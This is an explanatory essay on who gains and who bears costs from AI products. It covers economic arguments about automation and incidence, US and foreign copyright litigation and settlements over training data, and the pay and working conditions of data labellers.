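# Who gains from AI products and who bears their costs

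## What a claim about unequal gains and costs has to show

Artificial intelligence (AI) products, such as chatbots, coding assistants and image generators, bring gains to some people and costs to others. Companies, economists and workers' organisations disagree about who gains and who bears the costs. Critics of the industry argue that owners, large firms and well-placed users take most of the gains, while workers, creative professionals and the general public bear much of the cost. This is a distributional argument, which concerns how gains and losses are divided among groups rather than their total. A product can make a country richer but leave many of its people poorer, and it can lose money for its investors but still benefit its users.

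A chain of payments links the parties. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train AI models by running a program over huge amounts of text, images or other data until it can produce similar material. Chip companies, chiefly Nvidia, sell the processors for this work, and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon rent out the data centres that house them. Deployers are the employers, agencies and businesses that use an AI system on or for other people. Users ask the products questions and act on the answers.

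Critics count three other groups among the likely losers. Workers include people whose tasks AI can do and data labellers, who are paid to sort, rate and correct training material. Rightsholders are the writers, artists and publishers who own the copyright in much of that material. Ratepayers are the households and businesses that pay regulated electricity bills. Many people belong to several groups. A freelance illustrator may draft her invoices with a chatbot, own some Microsoft shares through a pension and buy power from the utility that supplies a data centre.

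### The critics' case

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) makes one of the broadest claims. It was published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, and it focuses less on whether ChatGPT is useful than on whether the power of the companies behind it is good for society. It argues that few companies can afford the computing power, data and staff that large models need, so the firms that already dominated search, advertising and office software have a head start in AI. Those firms, the report argues, then shift their risks onto others by obtaining cheap electricity and tax exemptions for data centres, which leaves households and state treasuries with part of the bill even if demand for AI collapses. It also argues that deployers mostly use AI "on us, not by us". For example, an employer sets quotas with it or a benefits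 agency screens claims with it, and the people affected cannot opt out. The report concludes that the benefits "accrue to companies, not to workers or the public at large".

That conclusion goes further than their evidence. The cases they collect document serious harm, some of it from benefit-fraud software older than today's chatbots, but a set of failures cannot show how gains and losses add up across a whole technology. They also report that OpenAI lost $5 billion and that AI companies lose money on every user they gain. If so, investors were paying part of the cost of serving users, and that gain went to users rather than the companies.

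Researchers at the institute Data & Society focus on work. *Generative AI and Labor* (Nguyen and Mateescu, 2024) describes how AI draws on labour at every stage. Data workers clean and label the training material, artists and writers supply it without having agreed to, and call-centre transcripts record the phrases staff use to calm angry customers, which a model can then reproduce. *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto, 2026) covers AI in the workplace. Managers choose the measure of efficiency, and a measure that leaves out care or reliability can be used to justify understaffing and lower pay. The report draws on 15 interviews with 21 experts, most of them close to workers and their organisations. Interviews like these are good for finding a mechanism but can't measure the size of its effect.

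In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue against the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that better technology raises wages and eventually benefits everybody. Johnson objects to the word "eventually" because, as he told Viswanath in *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, the gains took about 120 years to arrive in Britain, from the 1720s to the 1840s. Acemoglu and Johnson also cite medieval England, where, according to a summary by MIT Sloan (2023), peasants gained no net wealth between 1100 and 1300 while the cathedrals went up.

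Acemoglu and Johnson argue that an employer has a reason to pay a worker more when a machine raises what that worker adds to output. A machine that merely takes over the task gives no such reason, and if it does the task no better than the person did, customers gain little either. Johnson's example of this "so-so automation" is a burger chain that takes drive-through orders by chatbot, which improves neither the burger nor the cook's pay. For wages to rise, technology has to create new tasks for people, and workers need enough bargaining power to claim a share. Both conditions held in the United States after the Second World War, when unions accepted new machinery and insisted that employers train union members to run it. Acemoglu says that he and Johnson do not oppose automation and that blocking it would be hugely costly.

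### The case for broad benefit

Developers point to how many people use their products. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users at 1 billion, across income levels and age groups, and describes AI as able to transform how people learn, create and take part in the economy. In an earlier paper, extracted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI set the aim that living standards should rise for all, partly through lower costs. But OpenAI concedes to critics that broad access is only part of the matter, and that whether AI serves the many or the few will also depend on how societies distribute its benefits. The number of users is good evidence that people find the product useful enough to open, but weak evidence of how much each of them gains and no evidence of what anyone else loses.

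Economists who expect broad gains base their case on two centuries of growth. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which gave its 2025 economics prize to Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, sets out the argument in the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025). Income per person in Britain and Sweden barely grew between the early 14th and early 18th centuries, despite the printing press. Over the past 200 years it has grown by around 1.5% a year, enough to double in about 47 years, and people also got better medicine, heating and food. This growth comes from creative destruction, in which a company with a better product takes the market from the company that held it, and later loses it to another in the same way. The Academy says that employees as well as firms lose in the process, and suggests protecting workers but not jobs.

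The two camps agree on more of the history than their tone suggests. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, argue that the fears of the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of 1811–16, did not come true. But they also report that the real incomes of most domestic workers and independent artisans fell as factories spread, and they cite an estimate that wages in the mid-1850s were less than 30% above those of the 1780s. Like Acemoglu and Johnson, they credit the later recovery largely to new kinds of work. The two camps disagree about how much of that recovery came by itself and how much workers had to win. Mokyr and colleagues also write that early machines could replace only a limited number of human activities, so the 19th century becomes a less reassuring precedent as the range of tasks AI can take over widens.

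### What the public thinks

Americans lean towards the critics. Gallup interviewed 3,270 US adults between 4 and 11 May 2026 for its yearly survey with Bentley University. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% think AI does more harm than good, 9% think the reverse, and 52% see equal amounts of each. The 39% is up from 31% a year earlier but about the same as the 40% in 2023. Among adults under 30, it is 47%. Question wording strongly affects such results. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about people's own day-to-day lives, listed no middle answer, and found that 55% expected more harm and 34% more good.

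These figures matter to politicians and to companies that want customers' trust, but they cannot show who bears a cost. Gallup asked people to judge AI's overall effect, which doesn't measure how harm is divided among groups. The 79% who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years are making a forecast. People also cannot see most of the relevant flows of money. A household cannot tell from its electricity bill how much of an increase comes from a data centre, and a shopper cannot tell whether a shop kept its savings from AI or used them to cut prices.

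### Who pays first and who pays in the end

Economists use "incidence" to mean who ends up bearing a cost or receiving a gain, regardless of who pays or is paid first. A shop sends sales tax to the government, but if it raised its prices by the full amount of the tax, its customers bore the tax. Pass-through is the share of a change in a firm's costs that reaches customers through prices, and it depends heavily on competition. In textbook models with a constant cost per unit, perfectly competitive firms pass on all of a cost saving, while a monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve passes on half.

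A made-up example shows how one saving can be divided. A translation agency charges $100 a document. It then buys an AI system from a developer, keeps the translator on to check the results, and cuts its price to $70.

| Per document | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | $100 | $70 | client gains $30 |
| Translator receives | $70 | $20 | translator loses $50 |
| Developer receives | $0 | $10 | developer gains $10 |
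| Agency's other costs | $20 | $20 | none |
| Agency keeps | $10 | $20 | agency gains $10 |

The agency's costs fell by $40 and its price by $30, so the pass-through is 75%. The gains total $50, and so does the translator's loss. If nothing else changed, money would only have moved from the translator to the winners, and the developer would still have to pay for its computers. The overall gain comes from the translator's freed hours and any extra documents that clients order at the lower price. If she fills those hours with other work that pays $30, her loss falls to $20 and the winners still gain $50.

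The winners could pay the translator $20 and still keep $30 between them. Economists call a change that helps somebody and leaves nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker standard, under which the winners must gain enough to be able to compensate the losers, whether or not they ever do. The agency's change already meets the weaker standard, but it is a Pareto improvement only if somebody actually pays the translator her $20. Much of the quarrel over AI comes from people using different standards without saying so, since a forecast that AI will raise national income is at best a forecast that compensation will be possible. Growth makes compensation easier but doesn't guarantee it. *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, argues that a society with growing resources can decide how to guide the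 growth, while one without them has to take from some groups to benefit others.

### Losses from competition and losses from pollution

Economists seldom count a loss like the translator's against a new product, because it came from a change in price, and every dollar she lost went to the client, the agency or the developer. By contrast, if pollution from a data centre's diesel generators damages the neighbours' lungs, nobody gains the health that the neighbours lose. This harm is an external cost, which is a cost that a sale imposes on people who are neither buyer nor seller.

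People also buy too much of a product when its price leaves out an external cost. Suppose a service costs $70 to provide, sells for $70 and does $10 of harm to the neighbours. A client who values it at $75 will buy it, gaining $5 while the neighbours lose $10, so the sale leaves them $5 worse off overall. A $10 tax would prevent that sale. A tax to protect the translator would mostly prevent sales that do more good than harm, so the usual advice is to charge for pollution, allow competition and directly help the people it hurts.

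Economists have found a gap in this advice. In Aghion and Howitt's model, as the Nobel Prize paper explains, a firm with a slightly better product can take all the profit from the old one, so its reward may exceed what society gains. This effect, called business stealing, can make investment in new technology too high. But later inventors also build on earlier work without paying for its full value, which can make investment too low. Either effect can be the larger one.

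Critics also find the distinction too narrow in other ways. If we only add up dollars, thirty clients who save $1 each cancel out one person who loses $30, even if the clients barely notice and the loser badly needs the money. The distinction also assumes that a rival simply did the job more cheaply, but Nguyen and Mateescu describe products that contain the losers' own work. A translator whose past translations trained the system can object as a supplier as well as a competitor. Losses from competition can also harm other people. Mokyr and colleagues mention research suggesting that crime rose among 19th-century workers whose skills machines had made worthless. By contrast, the loss of the benefits claimant whom faulty software rejects already fits the definition of an external cost, because she neither bought nor sold the system.

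The economists' distinction still holds despite these objections, but in a more limited role. If a loss from competition were enough to condemn a product, any established trade could stop any cheaper rival. The Academy counts blockades by threatened groups among the dangers to growth. Losses from competition belong in the account of who lost, but they do not by themselves show that the product did harm on balance.

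### Four tests

A claim that AI leaves a particular group worse off has to show that the loss is real, that AI caused it, that it falls on that group, and that nothing makes up for it. A claim that AI benefits a group has to show the same about the gain, including that no loss cancels it out.

A claimed cost is real only if it has already happened or follows from a well-supported forecast. Brennan and colleagues are sceptical even of figures that would help their own side. They note that forecasts of data centres' electricity demand may be too high, because one project often applies to several utilities and each counts the request. Future bills calculated from an inflated forecast would also be too high.

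Showing that AI caused an outcome requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI. Mateescu and colleagues write that Salesforce, Amazon and Walmart used AI as an excuse to lay off tens of thousands of people. If so, the layoffs had some other cause and are not evidence of what AI can replace. The excuse may still have done harm by making the cuts easier to defend, but that claim needs its own evidence.

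The third test is incidence, or who ultimately bears a cost. When a state exempts a data centre from sales tax, its treasury loses the revenue first, but residents may then pay higher taxes or get worse schools. If the company would otherwise have built in another state, however, the exemption loses the treasury no revenue, and residents bear other costs, perhaps through their power bills.

The last test is whether the offset reaches the people who bore the loss in time to help them. An illustrator who loses half her commissions and gets a free chatbot has gained something, but hardly as much as she lost. The children of the handloom weavers could become engineers and telegraph operators, as Mokyr and colleagues point out, but their parents did not have that choice.

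## Training on writers', artists' and publishers' work without payment

Developers train AI models on books, news articles, pictures, songs and computer code. Copyright protects much of this material, and for most of it the developers neither asked permission nor paid. Copyright owners had filed dozens of lawsuits by July 2026, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Harfield (2026) counted eight new ones in November in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*. Most of the American cases depend on fair use, the legal defence that permits some copying of protected works without the owner's consent.

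### How a book becomes training data

A developer first collects text in bulk. Programs called crawlers copy web pages, and books come from scans, publishers' files or pirate libraries. Anthropic downloaded books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), in June 2021 and July 2022, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Engineers then remove duplicates and junk, and software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number.

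During training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and a program compares the prediction with what the author wrote. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more likely. It repeats this trillions of times. In the process, the developer makes several copies of each work: the download, the cleaned file, the tokenised file and temporary copies in the computers' memory. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to reproduce their works, so the developer needs either permission or a legal defence for these copies.

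A trained model consists of parameters and does not contain its training files. A single book usually has only a tiny influence on how the model constructs sentences. The model retains much more of some works, usually because they appear many times in the training material. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest models tested had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely. The New York Times attached to its 2023 complaint against OpenAI examples of ChatGPT repeating long passages of its articles nearly word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had obtained them with manipulative prompts.

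### Why critics call it an unpaid transfer

Critics see writers and artists as suppliers whom AI developers should pay, as they pay for processors and electricity. On this view, part of the developers' revenue belongs to the people whose work made their models useful.

It is harder to say how much each writer, artist or publisher has lost. An author still has her work after it is copied, so her loss has to be either a licence fee she could have charged or sales she loses to the model's output. Suppose a developer set aside $10 billion for everyone whose text it used and divided the money by length. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a 90,000-word novel is roughly 120,000 tokens, or one part in 125 million. The novelist would receive about $80. The total transfer can therefore be very large even though almost every contributor's share is small. Dividing the money by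 quality would give the novelist more, since a page of edited prose probably improves a model more than a page of forum posts, but there is no agreed way to measure the difference.

Whether she has lost a licence fee at all depends on whether the law lets her charge one.

### The four factors

Congress wrote fair use into the Copyright Act of 1976 and listed four factors that judges must weigh together. The first is the purpose of the copying, especially whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new. The second is the nature of the work, because a novel gets stronger protection than a factual report. The third is how much of the work the copier took, and the fourth is how the copying affects the market for the original.

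Two older precedents favor different sides. In 2015 a federal appeals court let Google scan millions of library books without permission, because the public could search them but see only snippets. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait of the musician Prince based on a photographer's picture. The justices held that a new meaning does not excuse a commercial copy that serves much the same purpose as the original.

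Stephanos Bibas was the first US judge to apply the fair-use factors to AI training, in Thomson Reuters' suit against the legal-research start-up Ross Intelligence. Englund and Marino (2025) summarise his findings, and the table compares them with those of two California judges who ruled on chatbots four months later.

| Factor | Thomson Reuters v. Ross (February 2025) | Bartz v. Anthropic, training copies (June 2025) | Kadrey v. Meta (June 2025) |
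|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | against fair use | for fair use | for fair use |
| Nature of the work | for | against | against |
| Amount taken | for | for | for |
| Effect on the market | against | for | for, on the evidence offered |
| Result | not fair use | fair use | fair use |

In all three cases, the side that won on the purpose of the use and its effect on the market won the case. Developers nearly always copy whole works, but this has counted little against them because judges have mostly asked how much of the copied text reaches the public.

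### Two California rulings

The authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic over its use of their books. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup found the training highly transformative because Claude learned from the books to write something different, and the authors did not allege that its answers copied their books. He compared their worry that Claude's writing would compete with their books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write will produce more rival books. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages. But he did not excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated copies to build a permanent library.

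Under Alsup's ruling, a developer has to pay for one copy of a book. If it buys that copy second-hand, the author receives nothing, because authors earn no royalty on resales.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta against 13 authors, among them Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman. He too found training highly transformative, but he thought Alsup had dismissed the harm to the market too readily. Llama could not reproduce more than 50 words of any of the authors' books, so it did not replace them by copying. Chhabria did not count lost licence fees, because the authors were entitled to fees only if the training was not fair use, which was the question he had to decide. He was most concerned that a model could flood the market with competing books. He thought this would often defeat fair use, but the authors had barely argued it and had offered no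 useful evidence. He stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful in general, and his ruling bound only those 13 authors.

So developers won both cases on training, but Chhabria had in effect told the next plaintiffs what to argue.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence lost its appeal against Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes summarising the points of law in each judgment. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how Ross used the headnotes. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, which the contractor labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor and its subcontractor took many of the questions from headnotes, and most of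 the "great" passages were ones Westlaw had linked to the same headnote. Ross's program learned from the memos which passages answer which questions. It then searched about ten million uncopyrighted judgments and showed users the passages it found, but never the headnotes.

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copyright protects Westlaw's headnotes and that Ross's copying of 2,243 of them was not fair use. Ross had used them for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's and wanted to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to Ross. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She noted that Ross's AI was not generative, since it wrote nothing new. Thomson Reuters had urged the judges to keep the ruling narrow. According to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, the company conceded in its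 brief that copying for AI might be fair use in other circumstances.

Both camps doubt that the limit will hold. Madigan (2026) makes the rightsholders' case in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Their strongest point is that Ross lost even though its users never saw a copied headnote, so a chatbot developer cannot win merely by showing that its output contains no copied text. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, had criticized Bibas's earlier ruling for leaving unclear how Ross differs from generative AI, or from plagiarism detectors and digital libraries, which courts have allowed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital-rights group, had backed Ross on appeal alongside library associations and the Internet Archive. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*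 (2026) argues that the judges misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not cover words when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. This objection has some force for a headnote that follows a judge's own wording, but very little for a novel, because a novelist can express an idea in many ways.

The best argument for treating chatbots differently is that Ross built a substitute for the product it copied from, whereas people don't ask Claude questions instead of reading a particular thriller. This argument is weaker for news, since a reader who gets the substance of an article from a chatbot may not visit the newspaper. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in California or New York, where rightsholders have brought many of the chatbot cases. As of 5 November 2026, American courts had not settled whether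 companies may train on copyrighted work, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

### What the Bartz settlement paid

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated copies, and in August 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

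To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, an ASIN. Its owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The second requirement follows the US rule for statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. The five-year limit applies because the law presumes that the facts in a registration made within that time, including who owns the work, are correct. About 500,000 titles qualified, out of 7 million downloaded copies, according to the Authors Guild. Many of the copies were duplicates, so a smaller share of distinct books was excluded than of copies. The objectors included several Italian publishers, and authors whose publishers had never registered their books. They kept the right to sue, but without timely registration they would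 have to prove their actual losses. Macmillan offered to compensate its own authors for its failures to register.

Owners claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 listed works (91.3%), while the typical claim rate in class actions is about 10%. The lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund, then 12.5%. Judge Martínez-Olguín awarded them nearly 6.8%, which was still 3.75 times the value of their hours at their usual rates. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculations, which match the amounts in the court's order.

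| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | $101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | $2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration | $18,220,000 |
| Awards to three lead plaintiffs | $45,000 |
| Left for owners | $1,377,538,692 |
| Per claimed work | about $3,127 |
| Author's half under the default split | about $1,564 |

Unclaimed money goes to the owners who did claim. If every owner had claimed, each work would have brought about $2,855. Payments on undisputed claims began in the week of 23 November 2026 with a first payment of $2,203.56 a work, about 70% of the total. Anthropic had to pay the rest within 30 days of its stock-market flotation in mid-November.

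Authors resented splitting the settlement with publishers more than the lawyers' fees. By default, the publisher of a trade or university press book gets half the payment if its contract is still in force, because many contracts divide the proceeds of copyright suits that way. Self-published authors, and authors who have regained their rights, keep the whole payment. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the settlement list and stood to receive about $21 million. It gets no more per book than the author does, but most authors have only a few books. An author with one eligible book gets a modest one-off cheque.

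Some objectors said the total was too low. Statutory damages run from $750 a work for ordinary infringement to $150,000 for wilful infringement, and the maximum for every listed work would have totalled $72 billion. Martínez-Olguín answered that the authors might have lost at trial or on appeal and received nothing. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement.

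The payment doesn't set a price for training, because Alsup had certified the class only over the piracy. Anthropic also told the court that no part of either pirate collection was in the training material of any model it had released commercially. The Associated Press (2026) nevertheless described the money as payment for using pirated books to train Claude. Owners of the listed works did give up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of them, including for training, but they kept any claims over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

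### The dispute over market dilution

Chhabria's idea, known as market dilution, is that AI output harms authors by flooding the market for works of the same kind, even when it copies none of them. It is now central to *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, which combines suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The plaintiffs include the New York Times, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the Authors Guild and novelists such as George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. Outsiders filed 56 briefs, probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, reports that 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither side, and that at least 44 discuss market dilution.

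Supporters of the theory rely on the wording of the statute. Congress told judges to consider the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value, and did not limit this to effects that come from copied sentences. On this reading, judges could consider the lost earnings of romance novelists when a developer copies thousands of their books and sells a model that writes new ones. The Association of American Publishers warns of lost revenue and visibility in a "flood of AI-generated books". Unions in the creative industries quote an early OpenAI employee's prediction that writers of genre fiction would worry more about being replaced on Amazon as the models improved. Chhabria had already answered Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren by saying that one person with a model can produce countless novels in an afternoon, which a class of pupils cannot do.

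Opponents reply that copyright protects an author's expression but does not protect her from competition. Authors Alliance, where Kang works, calls dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation gives the example of a reader who buys AI-assisted romances instead of *Bridgerton*. If those books copy nothing from Julia Quinn, she has no right under copyright law to keep them off the market. Authors Alliance adds that judges could not confine such a rule to AI, and that courts could also apply it to critics, teachers or search engines whose copying helped other people write.

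The weakest part of the theory is causation. If OpenAI had left one novelist's books out of the training data, ChatGPT would write romances just as well, and she would face the same flood of competing books. If it had left out every copyrighted novel, the model would probably write worse fiction, but nobody knows how much worse. A developer with a large budget could license enough novels to close much of the gap, and the authors it did not license would then lose just as much to cheap AI-written books. The theory is therefore a better argument for making developers pay authors as a group than for any one author's claim. It also depends on evidence from book and freelance markets that sales have fallen.

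If Stein accepts the dilution argument, developers will have a strong reason to buy licences even for models that never reproduce a sentence from their training data. If he rejects it, authors whose books a model does not reproduce will rely mainly on the argument that developers deprived them of licence fees.

### Who gets paid for licences

That argument has become stronger since 2023, because developers have begun to buy licences, and each one helps to show that there is a market for the works they did not pay for. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, told Stein that there is now a robust market. It pointed to OpenAI's agreement with the publisher Axel Springer, Amazon's with the New York Times, and Stability AI's with the music companies Universal and Warner. In a 1994 case against the oil company Texaco, the appeals court that covers New York counted lost licence fees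 because publishers already had a workable way to sell permission to photocopy. In *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*, filed for Thomson Reuters, the law professors Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025) likewise deny that the reasoning is circular.

Most of the money goes first to large rights holders. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, and that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. American newspapers generally own what their staff write, so whether a reporter gets any of this money depends on her contract or her union. The same is true of a musician whose label owns the recordings. Freelancers who kept their rights can license their work, but a developer has little reason to negotiate with one person over a few hundred articles.

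Book publishers have sometimes shared licensing fees with authors. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered some non-fiction authors $2,500 a title for a three-year licence to a technology company. HarperCollins would keep the other half of the company's $5,000 payment, and authors could refuse. Some academics, however, learned only afterwards that Taylor & Francis had sold Microsoft access to its catalogue. Under such licences developers do pay, but creators may still receive nothing, because their share depends on contracts that most of them signed before there was a market for training data.

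### The rules in Britain, the European Union and Australia

Other countries have statutes that settle much of what American judges decide case by case. A 2019 EU directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved that right. Owners of online works must reserve it in a machine-readable form. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to respect these reservations and publish a summary of their training material. This system favours owners who know about the rule and control the websites that carry their work. An illustrator whose pictures circulate on other people's pages may have no practical way to opt out. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. The court held that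 a model that has memorised song lyrics contains copies of them, and that the text and data mining exception does not cover those copies.

UK law is stricter on paper, since its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's, and musicians and writers campaigned hard against it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left the training rules unchanged and required ministers to report on the subject. British law does not reach training abroad, which limits the effect of its stricter rules. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its main training claim against Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the company had trained its model in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that the model itself was not an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures.

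Australia has no general fair-use defence, only exceptions for particular purposes such as research and criticism. In October 2025 its government ruled out a new exception for text and data mining. The issue is still open, and Harfield reports that opposition to an AI copyright proposal was growing in November 2026.

### What developers reply

Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) reports technology companies' argument that their systems study works to learn how to create new content. People also learn to write by reading, and they don't owe money to the writers who influence them. This comparison persuaded Judge Alsup, and it describes well what a model does with most of its training material. But a developer makes several copies of a novel that the law recognises, while a reader who remembers it makes none. The comparison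 also fails for works that a model can recite. It therefore supports developers on the purpose of the copying, but does little to settle what they owe when the result competes with the people whose work they used.

Developers also argue that nobody could license every work. A model draws on billions of web pages, many by people who left no name or address, and finding an owner can cost more than any sensible fee. The Bartz settlement is a rare test of this argument for books. The administrator's notices reached possible owners of 480,114 works, or 99.5% of the list, and it estimated its whole bill at about $15 million. That is roughly $31 a work, far less than the owners received. Owners of registered books with ISBNs are easier to find, though, and no such register exists for forum posts or photographs. The developers' argument is therefore much stronger for the open web than for published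 books. Collective licences or levies would avoid bargaining with each owner, but individual owners would lose some control.

The argument that strict rules favour the richest firms bears most directly on who gains. At $3,000 a title, half a million books cost $1.5 billion. Google could pay that, but a start-up or a university could not, and an owner can refuse to license a rival at any price. Thomson Reuters, for example, declined to sell a licence to the legal-research company Ross, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, and trained its own search tool on the same headnotes. Ross has since gone out of business. Newer legal-research companies took Ross's side in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025).

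Free copying does not let small firms compete equally either. The computing power needed to train a leading model is so expensive that small firms are mostly shut out even if books are free, and even Alsup's rule favours a company that can afford to buy and scan millions of them. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Stein that OpenAI's unlicensed copying was itself a competition problem. Chhabria gave little weight to the warning that requiring payment would stop the technology. He wrote that the companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from it, and that if they needed the books as badly as they said, they would find a way to pay for them. That reasoning is convincing for Meta but much less so for a firm the size of Ross.

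## The people who label data and moderate content for AI models

Developers pay the people who prepare training data and check what models write, unlike most of the authors whose work they copied. The dispute is about how much of the money reaches these workers, how the work affects their health and how suddenly they can lose it.

### What data workers do

Some kinds of AI training require people to label the right answers. To teach a car's software to recognise pedestrians, for example, workers mark the pedestrians in thousands of pictures, and the software learns to reproduce the marks. A model that learns to predict the next token doesn't need labels, because the text already contains the right answer.

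Once a chatbot writes fluently, people teach it which answers to give. They write sample answers or choose the better of two replies to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the chosen ones. Specialised subjects need more guidance. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes workers who sort and annotate material so that a model can learn to write autopsy reports. Lawyers and bankers grade a model's briefs and memos against a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain.

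Other workers label violent and sexual material so that software can filter it out. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. Some described child abuse, murder and torture in detail. Sama's staff labelled the passages, and OpenAI used the labels to train a program that detects such text. OpenAI later built the program into ChatGPT.

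Content moderators do similar work when they decide which posts to remove from social networks. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) points out that platforms also use those decisions to train automatic filters. But Facebook would need moderators even if chatbots didn't exist, so harm to its moderators is weaker evidence about the effects of AI products on workers than harm to Sama's labellers.

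### Where the money from one hour goes

Developers rarely hire these workers themselves. Some buy the work from outsourcing firms such as Sama or Teleperformance, which employ staff in offices, while others use online platforms. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most workers find tasks through platforms such as Appen and Clickworker, which treat them as independent "work providers" rather than employees.

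For one project, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drew these figures from contracts, payslips and interviews with four Sama employees. Documents that CBS News reviewed show the same contract price.

The table compares that hour with one at Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to train models. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor advertises an average rate of $86 an hour, and the research firm Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of what clients pay. These two figures imply the client's price.

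| One hour of work | Sama for OpenAI, 2021–22 | Mercor, average |
|---|---|---|
| Client pays | $12.50 | about $123–143 |
| Worker receives | $1.32–2.00 after tax | $86 before tax |
| Worker's share | 11–16% | 60–70% |

Sama disputed the pay figures and told Perrigo that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, which would be 30% of the price. The rest had to cover the office, benefits, supervisors and quality checkers, while Mercor's contractors work from home and bear many such costs themselves. The gap between the shares of the price that go to workers at the two companies is therefore smaller than it looks. The gap in hourly pay is still large, since even Sama's highest figure is less than a twentieth of Mercor's average.

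### Investigations and lawsuits in Kenya

About three dozen people worked on the OpenAI project. The junior labellers earned a basic salary of $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. Three workers told Perrigo they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed described lasting mental scars and said counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time.

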